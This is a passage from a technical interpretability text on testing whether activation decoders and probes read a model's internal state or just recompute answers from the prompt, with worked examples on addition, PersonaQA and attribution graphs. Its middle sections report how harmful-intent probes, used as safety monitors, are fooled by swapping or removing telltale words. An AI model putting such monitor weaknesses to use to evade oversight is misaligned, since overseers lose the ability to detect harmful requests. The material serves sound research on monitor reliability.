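Tracing an answer to particular inputs can sometimes do better. The researcher replaces the activation at one token $i$ with a neutral one, such as the average, and measures how much less probable the decoder's answer $y$ becomes:

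$$\Delta_i=\log p(y\mid H,Q)-\log p(y\mid H_{i\to\text{neutral}},Q).$$

A large $\Delta_i$ means that the decoder's answer depends on the activation at position $i$. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at the "7" in "7 + 5 =" cannot contain the carry bit, because the model computes that activation before it reads the 5. If replacing it changes the decoder's answer, the decoder is using the first digit and not just a finished carry bit. If the answer depends only on the activation at the equals sign, the decoder could be using the digits or the carry bit, since both could be present there. A small $\Delta_i$ does not prove that the decoder ignores the information at position $i$. When two positions hold the same digit, replacing either one alone may change nothing, so the researcher should also replace groups of positions.

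The same procedure works on other inputs. With a concept decoder, a researcher can switch off one concept at a time. If switching off the legal concept stopped the decoder from mentioning liability, that concept would explain the decoder's answer but not the target model's refusal. In the two-stage method, the researcher can delete a sentence from the recovered text and ask the question again.

### A latent state that the model bypasses

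Similar audits apply when the candidate state is part of the target model's design. In latent visual reasoning, a model generates a series of vectors, called latents, before it answers a question about an image. The model receives each latent back as input, much as it would a word it had just written. Training makes the latents more like an encoding of the relevant part of the image, on the assumption that the model will use this visual evidence to answer.

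Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, tested that assumption on five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. They trained linear probes to predict the correct option, A to D, on 191 visual search questions. The probes scored between 48.7% and 69.1% at the position where the model produces its answer, and between 32.5% and 41.9% at the latent that the model feeds back to itself.

Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 25%, but A was correct for 71 of the 191 questions, so always choosing A would score 37%. For four of the five variants, the probe on the latent scored below that. Probes on the average activation of the question's tokens, which the model computes before it generates any latents, scored between 43.9% and 62.2%. Much of what could be decoded at the answer position was therefore available without the latents.

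A latent could represent a red scarf without revealing whether "red" is option A or option C, so the low score at the latents does not prove that they contain no visual evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the model's answers depend on the latents at all. They set the latents to zero, added noise at three strengths, and replaced them with latents from other questions. Across all five variants, no change moved accuracy by more than 4.2 percentage points, or eight questions. In the variant with the largest shift, all of these changes improved accuracy. In the standard variant, latents from other questions gave slightly better results than the model's own.

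Earlier work judged latents by their similarity to the image encodings they were supposed to match. In this study, the two variants that matched most closely were the least accurate, about 13 points below the standard variant. Five variants from a single small model are weak evidence of a general rule, but they do show that a vector can closely match its intended content while the model relies almost entirely on something else to answer.

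## Testing where the prompt and the state disagree

Blanking or swapping a decoder's activations removes the prompt information and the candidate state together. To find out which one the decoder follows, a researcher needs a disagreement set, which is a collection of test cases where the two imply different answers.

### Why a new dataset is not enough

A more familiar check, which exposes some shortcuts, is to test the decoder on a topic or dataset it wasn't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones in seven language models. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar collections of malicious prompts.

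A decoder can also pass this check while using a shortcut, because some shortcuts work on new inputs too. A decoder that recovers two digits and adds them itself will give the right sum for pairs it has never seen. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) describes probes for malicious intent that scored almost perfectly across datasets but failed once the most predictive words were removed. The human simulator in the diamond example would likewise pass in any new vault where the video is accurate.

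The test therefore has to break the link between prompt and state. Let $g(x)$ be the answer that prompt $x$ suggests to someone with general knowledge, and $z(x)$ the answer that follows from the target model's state. The disagreement set is

$$D=\{x : g(x)\neq z(x)\}.$$

On this set, a researcher should report how often the decoder's answer equals $z(x)$ and how often it equals $g(x)$. For yes-or-no questions, the two shares add to 100%. For other questions, some answers may match neither, which suggests that the decoder has failed altogether. Since nobody can observe Z directly, the researcher has to infer $z(x)$ from the target's training or behaviour.

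There are four practical ways to build such a set:

| Method | What the prompt suggests | What the target may hold | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the target facts that the decoder lacks | A guess from general knowledge | The taught fact | The fact may be missing from the activations that the decoder receives |
| Give one prompt to models with different training | The same answer for every model | A different answer in each model | The decoder may recognise the model and recall an answer |
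| Collect cases that the target gets wrong | The correct answer | The mistaken value | The mistake may arise after the state |
| Remove or balance the words that reveal the label | Nothing, or the wrong label, from the words alone | A judgement about the whole prompt | The decoder may work out the judgement itself |

### Teaching the target invented facts

Li and colleagues used the first method when they built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Li and colleagues had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all. They then fine-tuned a target model, but not the verbalizer, on these texts. Karvonen and colleagues also use PersonaQA to test activation oracles.

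The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version keeps the names but reassigns the attributes at random, so Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version uses invented names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

For the test, the target read only the words "My name is" followed by a person's name, a prompt that did not occur in its training. The verbalizer received the resulting activations and had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for". A prompt-only baseline received the same sentence and question as text. With Llama as both target and verbalizer, the methods had these accuracies:

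| Version and method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: prompt only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original: Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original: trained verbalizer | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled: prompt only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled: Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
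| Shuffled: trained verbalizer | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy: all three methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the original version, the trained verbalizer named the right country with an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.36 for the prompt-only baseline. The verbalizer's accuracy fell to 0.03 when the attributes no longer suited the names, and to 0.00 on the fantasy version. With Ministral, the three accuracies were 1.00, 0.01 and 0.00. A study that used only the original version could have mistaken the verbalizer's lead over the baseline for evidence of privileged information. Li and colleagues attribute that lead to the verbalizer's training in short answers.

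Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games in the shuffled version, but not much more than the repeated-sampling baseline described earlier.

Li and colleagues then scored the answers about the shuffled target a second time, against the original attributes, which this target had never learned. The trained verbalizer's accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on country, from 0.06 to 0.49 on music, from 0.01 to 0.42 on board games, and from 0.08 to 0.36 on sport. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the low scores alone, because it shows that the verbalizer nearly always named the country that the person's name suggests.

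The verbalizer may instead have read a real but outdated association in the target's activations. The target started as an ordinary Llama model, which presumably also associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, and fine-tuning may not have removed that association. The experiment can't rule this out, but in either case the verbalizer failed to report what the target had just learned.

### Whether the facts were there to read

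A verbalizer could score zero on the fantasy version either because it ignores the target's knowledge or because the target never learned the facts, so Li and colleagues first checked that the target had learned them. They gave the fantasy target sentence openings, such as a name followed by "is from", and it completed them with an accuracy of 0.86 for country, 0.92 for music, 0.68 for sport, 0.67 for food, 0.54 for drink and 0.50 for board games. A model without the fine-tuning scored zero on all six.

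That check used different prompts from the test. "Gravos Brixuna is from" requires the target to retrieve a country, whereas "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not. If the target retrieves the country only when the prompt requires it, the activations that the verbalizer received may not have contained it, in which case even a faithful verbalizer could not have reported it.

The fantasy version also requires the verbalizer to produce "Veloria", a word that was not in its training data. The verbalizer might detect the target's association with a place and still be unable to name it. The shuffled version avoids this problem because every verbalizer can produce the word "France", so an unfamiliar word might explain the zero but not the fall to 0.03.

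To find out whether the facts were present at all, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. The target model was trained on all 200. They trained the probes on its activations for 160 of these people, taken at layer 15 from the last token of "My name is [name]", and tested whether the probes could predict the attributes of the other 40. The trained verbalizer and Patchscopes were tested on the same 40 people, using a model that had first been given the texts about the 160.

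| Attribute | Target's own recall | Linear probe | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Drink | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Music | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

With ten equally common values, guessing would score 0.10. The probes scored 0.18 to 0.38, which suggests that the activation contains some information about most attributes, but far less than the target can produce when a sentence requires it. The probes may also have missed some information, since 160 examples are few for a vector of 4,096 entries. The country column is uninformative because the target itself could rarely give the correct country.

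Li and colleagues take the verbalizers' improvement over zero as a sign that a verbalizer must share the target's knowledge to describe it. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because the verbalizer had read nothing about the 40 test people and their attributes were arbitrary, so it could not have known the answers. It had learned from the other 160 people which countries, foods and sports exist in the fantasy world. That knowledge makes a lucky guess possible, especially for Patchscopes, which gets an attempt at every layer, but it would also help a verbalizer describe something it had detected in the activations. The small margins over chance are compatible with both explanations.

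### A verbalizer that knows more than the target

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which does not depend on whether the target retrieved a fact. The target was an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on facts about the fantasy people, and the verbalizer was the model trained on those facts. A faithful verbalizer should get every question wrong, because the target contains none of the facts.

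Across the six attributes, the trained verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Guessing explains some of these scores, since the trained verbalizer's 0.12 on country is about what picking one of ten countries at random would give. Its 0.45 on food is much too high for guessing, unless a few foods were far more common than the rest. The verbalizer most likely recovered the person's name from the activations and supplied the food from memory, as in the second panel of the Alice figure.

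The trained verbalizer averaged 0.27 across the attributes on the target that had not learned the facts and 0.24 on the one that had. The comparison is rough because the verbalizer had read about the people in the reverse test but not the 40 people in the earlier test. Even so, these verbalizers gave correct-looking descriptions of facts the target had not learned. In an audit, such an answer could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that a model was hiding something it had never learned.

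### One prompt, two models

A researcher can give exactly the same prompt to two target models that hold different answers to the same question. A decoder that relies only on the prompt and its own knowledge must give the same answer for both, so it can be right about at most one. Its accuracy over such pairs cannot exceed 50%, however well it recovers the prompt. The three Taboo models with different secret words met this condition. Li and colleagues recommend side-by-side comparisons of this kind and suggest building a dataset from inputs on which the target and the verbalizer would answer differently.

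They also ran a small version of the comparison. The prompt listed a person's country and favourite things, taken from the shuffled version of PersonaQA, and ended with "Their name is". The verbalizer had to name the person. One target had learned the shuffled facts, so it could in principle identify the person from the list, while the other had learned the original facts and could not. The same verbalizer, which had also learned the original facts, read both targets.

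The verbalizer produced at least part of the right name in up to 14% of cases when given the first target's activations, but never when given the second's. Both targets had received the same text, so the difference must have come from the targets.

The 14% came from the last two layers tested, where the target was about to output the person's first name. Patching a late activation into the same layer of a closely related model largely lets that model finish the target's computation. The verbalizer never produced a full name. It did have access to information missing from the prompt, but a researcher could have got the same first name by letting the target write its next word.

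This design requires the same decoder for every target, because a decoder copied from each target would contain that target's knowledge. The tested facts must also be absent from the decoder's training data. Fine-tuning can shift all of a model's activations in a characteristic direction, so a decoder trained on both targets could learn to recognise the model from this shift and recall that model's answer.

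### Cases that the target gets wrong

A target model's mistakes provide a disagreement set without any extra training. In these cases, the prompt determines the correct answer, but the model has computed a different one.

One-digit addition has only 100 possible prompts, so suppose that the adding model now handles two-digit numbers and that Z is the carry from the units to the tens. In a test of 1,000 sums, the model answers 980 correctly and 20 as if the carry were wrong. It might answer 62 to 47 + 25, for example, having dropped the carry from 7 + 5. One decoder reads the carry bit, and another recovers the digits and recomputes the carry. The researcher asks both whether the model carried and compares their answers with the carry implied by the model's output. The numbers are constructed:

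| Test cases | Decoder that reads the state | Decoder that recomputes |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary sums | 960 matches (98%) | 960 matches (98%) |
| 20 sums with the wrong carry | 18 matches (90%) | 1 match (5%) |
| All 1,000 sums | 978 matches (97.8%) | 961 matches (96.1%) |

The decoders' overall scores differ by 1.7 percentage points, which a reader could dismiss as noise, but on the 20 mistakes the gap is 85 points. These mistakes form the disagreement set, the only part of the test that separates the decoders. Because they make up only 2% of the test, averaging over all the sums nearly hides the difference. The researcher should report scores on the disagreement set separately.

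The choice of labels matters just as much. Most studies would use the correct carry as the label, since it is easy to calculate from the digits. When the model's state holds the wrong carry, a decoder that reads the state accurately would then be marked wrong, and one that recomputes the carry correctly would be marked right. The state-reading decoder would score lower overall, matching the label on 960 + 2 sums (96.2%), compared with 960 + 19 (97.9%) for the recomputing decoder.

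Twenty cases are enough here only because the difference is so large. The 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 97% for 18 matches out of 20, and about 1% to 24% for 1 out of 20. The researcher would need more mistakes to distinguish decoders with closer match rates. At an error rate of 2%, the model would make about 200 mistakes across all 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers (counting 00 to 09).

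*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) reports separate scores for a related problem, in which the classifier itself learns a shortcut. Singh fine-tuned a small Llama model to judge whether film reviews were positive, on data in which 99% of the examples had a planted cue, with negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The model was almost perfect on test reviews with the cue but scored 49.0% on reviews without it, where a model trained without the cue scored 93.2%. If 98% of a mixed test set had contained the cue, the overall score would have been about 99%.

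A high score on the target's mistakes is strong evidence against simple recomputation, but it has other possible explanations. The model may make mistakes in a predictable way, such as whenever the first number ends in 7. A decoder trained on the model's answers could learn that rule from the digits alone. A prompt-only baseline trained on the same answers would reveal this if the researcher also reports its score on the mistakes. In a late layer, the decoder might also detect that the model is about to print 62 and infer from the digits that the model dropped the carry. The decoder's prediction would then depend on the target's computation, but through the output rather than the carry bit.

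A low score is more ambiguous, because the model may compute the carry correctly but fail to add it to the tens in a later layer. For 47 + 25, the carry bit would then be 1, but the model would still print 62. A decoder that reads the bit perfectly would report a carry, as would the recomputing decoder, and neither would match the model's answer. The disagreement set should therefore include only mistakes that arise at or before the state the decoder is supposed to read.

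### Removing the words that give the label away

For probes that detect malicious prompts, the suspected shortcut is usually vocabulary or phrasing. Wang and colleagues first showed that such a shortcut was available. A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on the same datasets, mostly above 95%. A probe on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, was at least 94% accurate on familiar data.

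The researchers then used GPT-4o to make malicious requests harmless by replacing the dangerous words while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as harmless. Across three models and four datasets, probes that had scored at least 98.6% on the original data classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless.

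When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts as well, the probes classified about 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing typical of malicious datasets. The higher accuracy is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the earlier failure, because a probe that labels any unfamiliar prompt harmless would also do well on the rephrased prompts. The probes largely did this with unfamiliar malicious prompts in the first experiment. Testing malicious prompts in the new phrasing would distinguish the two explanations.

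Vocabulary also caused errors. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

The target models may still represent harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The models could evidently make the judgement, but the training data gave the probes an easier way to separate the classes. A model may also form an explicit judgement only when asked, in which case the activations given to the probes might not have contained one.

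*The Illusion of Intent* removes the most predictive words from the test prompts. Across several language models, this reduced the AUROC of the malicious-intent probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its information would fall to 0.5, the level of chance. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probes ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one more than nine times out of ten, so the remaining text still separated the classes, but in the opposite direction. Removing the words might itself have created this pattern, for example by leaving more gaps in the malicious prompts than in the harmless ones. The result shows that the probes depended heavily on those words, but not whether the models represent intent.

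Pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent avoid such gaps, because the researcher does not have to delete anything. *The Illusion of Intent* uses such pairs for both testing and training. In a small pilot study, probes trained on the pairs did substantially better on new pairs than ordinary probes did.

Other results suggest that probes for harmful intent can respond to more than the visible words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) confirms that probes often flag harmless biology prompts because of their terminology. It also reports that probes trained on a base model kept working, with an AUROC of up to 98.85%, on copies of the model fine-tuned to use a character-level cipher. The cipher changes how every word is written, so the probes could not have relied on spelling, but they could still have relied on vocabulary. A model that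 has learned the cipher may represent a toxin's enciphered name much as it represents the ordinary one.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that a linear direction fitted to 100 examples per class separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models. Some of these models had not been trained to refuse, and others had had their refusals removed, so the separation does not depend on refusal training. But all the models receive the same words, so we would expect separation in many models whether the direction follows intent or vocabulary, and distinguishing the two requires prompts with balanced wording.

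Balancing the words prevents a decoder from succeeding by counting words, but unlike the other three methods, it does not prevent the decoder from recomputing the answer from the prompt. If two prompts use the same words in a different order, their text still determines which one is malicious. A linear probe may be unable to work that out, but a verbalizer that recovers the whole prompt can.

### When the label and the dataset coincide

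In some datasets, the proposed state and an obvious feature of the prompt never disagree. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that language models have separate internal states for three kinds of reasoning. They gave 250 problems of each kind to Qwen3-14B. The deductive problems came from LogiQA 2.0, the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, and the abductive ones, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, from αNLI. At layer 32, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

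Each kind of reasoning had its own dataset, so the labels for reasoning type and dataset matched exactly, and a probe for the dataset also scored 100%. The datasets differ in subject and style, and αNLI has two answer options while the others have four. When Sahoo and colleagues left out αNLI, the probe still separated the other two almost perfectly, so the number of options was not the only cue.

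Sahoo and colleagues got their main result by trying to remove the format from the activations. They fitted a regression that predicts each activation from its dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the original separation came entirely from the format.

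The method would have given nearly the same result even if the model had a perfect internal marker for each kind of reasoning. Regressing out the dataset label subtracts each dataset's average activation. Because the dataset and the kind of reasoning always coincide, this also removes any average difference between kinds of reasoning, which a linear probe needs. Regressing out the carry label would remove a real carry bit in the same way. The bit is always 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so subtracting each group's average makes it 0 everywhere, and a probe trained on what remains would fail.

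Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but leave that analysis to future work. Their study shows that the reasoning labels were completely confounded with the datasets. This undermines the original 100% result but does not show that the model lacks distinct states for different kinds of reasoning.

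No statistical correction can separate two labels that never differ. Sahoo and colleagues recommend new benchmarks in which all three kinds of problem share a format and vocabulary, or comparisons between kinds of problem within a single dataset. A shared format and vocabulary would remove the easiest cues, but a probe could still identify a deductive problem from its content while the model solved it in some other way. A test for a reasoning state would have to label each problem by how the model solved it, and include problems of one kind that the model solved with another kind of reasoning.

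## Predicting how intermediate features change when the state is altered

Fine-tuned models and a model's own mistakes provide cases where the state doesn't match the prompt. Researchers who can edit activations can also create such cases by changing the candidate state while keeping the prompt the same. A decoder that depends only on the prompt must then predict that nothing will change.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello, used probes to edit the board position in its activations, and found that its next moves fitted the edited board. The edit clearly affected the output, but several mechanisms could have produced the same moves. A stricter test also requires predicting how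 the edit will change intermediate features, which are measurable quantities in the layers between the state and the output. If an edit produces the right output through the wrong mechanism, some of these features will probably not match the predictions.

### Flipping the carry

Suppose the adding model correctly answers 72 to "47 + 25 =". A researcher claims that a middle layer stores the carry along a unit vector $d$ in the activation at the equals sign. Before editing anything, the researcher picks some features in later layers at the same position and writes down how each should change if the carry were removed.

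| Feature in a later layer | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| The answer's tens digit is 7 | Falls |
| The answer's tens digit is 6 | Rises |
| The answer's last digit is 2 | None |
| The first number ends in 7 | None |
| The second number ends in 5 | None |

Each feature needs a fixed measurement, such as the score of a linear probe trained on unedited runs. Each prediction also needs an expected size of change, which the researcher can estimate from ordinary prompts with answers in the sixties and seventies. The researcher should settle all this in advance, because a layer has thousands of possible features and some will fit almost any explanation afterwards.

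To remove the carry, the researcher measures how far activations extend along $d$, on average, for prompts with a carry ($m_1$) and without one ($m_0$). The edit shifts the activation by the difference:

$$h' = h + (m_0-m_1)\,d.$$

The remaining layers run on $h'$, and the researcher measures the features again. The decoder receives $h$ and $h'$ separately, without being told which is the original. If its report switches from "carry" to "no carry", it has made the prediction in the table, and if its report stays the same, it has predicted no change. A decoder that recovers 47 and 25 from both activations and adds them will report a carry both times.

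The direction $d$ should not come from the decoder itself, because moving an activation along the decoder's weights will change the decoder's report even if the target model does not use that direction.

Checking the features that should stay the same helps catch a different mistake, which is treating an edit to the inputs as an edit to the carry. The linear probe described earlier predicted the carry from a layer that held only the two one-hot digits. Moving the activation along that probe's weights would alter the digits themselves. This might change both the answer and the report of a decoder that recomputes the carry. But the features for the input digits would also change, showing that the edit had not isolated a carry.

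The researcher then repeats the edit many times, replacing $d$ each time with a random direction of the same length. If these random shifts move the tens-digit features just as much, the model is reacting to the disturbance rather than to a missing carry.

### Scoring the prediction

Let $\Delta_j$ be the true change in feature $j$ and $\hat\Delta_j$ the predicted change. A simple score is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared true change:

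$$S = 1-\frac{\sum_j(\hat\Delta_j-\Delta_j)^2}{\sum_j\Delta_j^2}.$$

Suppose the feature for a tens digit of 6 rises by 0.8, the feature for a tens digit of 7 falls by 0.6, and the feature for the first number's last digit stays the same. The true change is then (0.8, −0.6, 0.0). If the decoder predicts (0.7, −0.5, 0.1), each entry is off by 0.1, and the squared errors add up to 0.03. The squared true changes add up to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so the score is 1 − 0.03/1 = 0.97. A decoder that predicts no change scores 0, because its squared errors equal the squared true changes.

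The score has no lower limit. Predicting the reverse of the true change gives −3, and predicting the right pattern at twice its size gives 0, the same as predicting nothing. Reporting the cosine similarity as well therefore helps, because it compares the direction of the predicted and true changes regardless of size. The cosine similarity is 0.99 for the first prediction and 1 for the doubled one.

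Features measured on a larger scale would dominate the sum, so the researcher should first divide each feature by its usual spread. Some edits change almost nothing, which makes the denominator tiny and the score erratic. Adding up the errors and the true changes separately over all test cases before dividing avoids this.

A predictor can score above zero without reading the state if it has information that an edit was made. It can compute the carry from the digits, flip it, and predict the consequences. The test set should therefore mix edits that flip the carry with edits that don't, such as the random shifts, and only the activations should show the predictor which kind was made.

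### Testing an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compares predicted and actual changes in intermediate features, although it tests a map of a model's computation and not a decoder. It approximates the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which has up to 30 million features, with at most a few hundred typically active at any one token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

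For a single prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. In this simplified copy of the model, the direct effect of a feature $s$ on the input to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is a fixed weight. A diagram of these effects, with the unimportant ones removed, is an attribution graph. Because the errors are added back, the copy matches the original model exactly on the unedited prompt, even if the two work differently. Only edits can reveal a difference.

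One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "calc: 36+59=". The graph has one path for the last digits and another for the approximate size of the numbers. On the first path, a feature for the last digits 6 and 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. On the second, the rough sizes of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92, and the two paths together give 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested these paths by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Reversing the size features did the opposite. These results matched the predictions about which intermediate features should change and which should stay the same.

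The output was harder to predict. When the feature for the 6 was reversed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the feature for the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

This example also shows why a candidate state may not exist. A person adding 36 and 59 on paper would carry a 1 from 6 + 9, but the paths in the graph reach 95 by combining "ends in 5" with "about 92", without a separate carry step. A probe could probably still predict the carry from Haiku's activations, since the last digits determine it. But a researcher who edited the activations along that probe's direction would have no good reason to expect the changes in the table above.

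Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same edits in the simplified copy and the original model. One layer after the edit, the two patterns of change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the normalisation divides by the squared true change, the score, one minus the error, is about 0.6. Rescaling the prediction could raise it only to 0.64, the square of the cosine. Errors grew over further layers, much faster in the predicted sizes of the changes than in their directions.

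The individual case studies are weaker tests than the procedure for the carry. The researchers usually edited whole groups of features and checked only whether other features rose or fell. They also tried several ranges of layers for each edit and reported the one with the largest effect, whereas a strict test would fix the range in advance. Finally, they froze the attention patterns during the edits, so both the prediction and the measurement would exclude any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

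### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained predictors for the results of activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with an activation from another. In one example, the target model completes "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a list of answers. The researchers replaced its activation at one token, across a block of eight or nine layers, with the average activation at the same token for "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether the answer changed, and to what.

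The predictor was a fine-tuned language model. It received the text of the prompt, the position and layers of the edit, and the new activation, which replaced a word in the predictor's input. It predicted whether the edit would change the answer and what the resulting answer would be. The table gives the percentage of cases in which both predictions were right.

| Predictor | Qwen3-8B as target | Llama-3.1-8B as target |
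|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the target | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| The same, trained without the new activation | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model, trained with the new activation | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| Untrained copy of the target | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, because a trained copy of the target did better than the other model. But this access may depend little on reading the activation. Without the activation (second row), the copies lost only 4.1 and 3.4 points and still did better than the other model did with it.

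There are two likely reasons. First, when an edit has no effect, the correct prediction is the target's original answer, which a copy of the target would tend to give anyway. Second, a predictor can often use an edit's position and layer to guess whether the output will change, without using the content of the new activation. In the Llama training data, edits at the original answer's position in the list of options changed the output in 96% of cases in layers 8 to 15, but in only 11% in layers 24 to 31. The researchers balanced the data to limit such regularities but could not remove them all.

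A baseline that predicts no change is too easy for such a predictor to beat. The fair comparison, shown in the second row, is a predictor given the same training and description of the edit but not the new activation. Li, Guo and colleagues also asked only about the output, so their results do not show whether a predictor could anticipate changes in intermediate features.

Even a predictor that depends on the edited activation may not have identified the candidate state. For example, a copy of the target model that receives the prompt and the edited activation could in principle run the remaining layers to get its predictions. It would predict outputs and intermediate features perfectly without representing "there is a carry" in any form it could report. Testing new kinds of edit would not reveal this, because the simulation works for any edit.

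The carry test avoids this problem by basing the prediction only on the decoder's report. The researcher writes down in advance what follows from "carry" and "no carry", so a decoder that can simulate the later layers but reports the wrong state gets no credit. The drawback is that the researcher needs a theory of what the state does.

### Changing what a program means

Intervening on activations requires at least a guess about where the state is. Jin and Rinard separated the model's contribution from the probe's without such a guess, by keeping the activations fixed and changing the labels.

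Their target was a transformer with 350 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on 500,000 short programs for a robot on a grid. Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of grids, each giving the state before and after the program ran. The programs used five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The training text never showed the grid partway through a program. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

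Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each step of the programs that the model wrote. A probe could score well because the model tracks the robot, or because of a surrogate shortcut, in which the activations contain only a record of the starting grid and the operations so far, and the probe learns to execute those operations itself.

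To distinguish the two, they gave the operations new meanings, ran the same programs again, and trained new probes to predict the new results from the old activations. One version swaps left and right. The other reassigns all five operations, so that "turn right" moves the robot forward, for example, and "move" turns it left. If the activations hold only a record of the operations, a probe should learn any of these meanings about equally well. The probes scored as follows, in per cent:

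| Probe | Original meaning | Left and right swapped | All operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| 1-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| 2-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original meaning, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents some of it. The advantage also grew as the model learned to write correct programs. Early in training, when the model repeated a single program regardless of the grids, probes scored highly on the original meaning but did as well with left and right swapped, so the comparison correctly provided no evidence that the model was tracking the robot.

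Unlike the random labels used to measure selectivity, these alternative labels follow rules that a probe could apply to a record of the operations. But in the harder version, a probe working from such a record has more turns to track. Originally, two of the five operations turn the robot and the two marker operations leave it where it is. After the reassignment, four of the five turn it. Some of the drop may come from this extra difficulty.

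Swapping left and right gives a cleaner comparison because it keeps the number of turns the same. The drop is also smaller, at 5.9 points for the linear probe and 1.7 for the larger MLP. We would expect a small drop even if the model tracks the robot, because a probe can often get the new position by reflecting the old one. So the method shows that the model contributed something but does not measure how much. The larger MLP's high scores on meanings the model never learned suggest that this probe can do much of the computation itself.

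### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

None of these probing scores shows that the model depends on the state. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 32 open-weight transformers, how well probes could extract syntactic structure from a model did not predict how well the model did on tests of specific points of English grammar. This does not show that any one model ignores its syntactic features, since a model might use a form of syntax that the probes missed.

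A more direct approach is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this amnesic probing. They removed the property by iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, deletes its direction from the activations, and repeats on what remains until no linear probe does better than chance.

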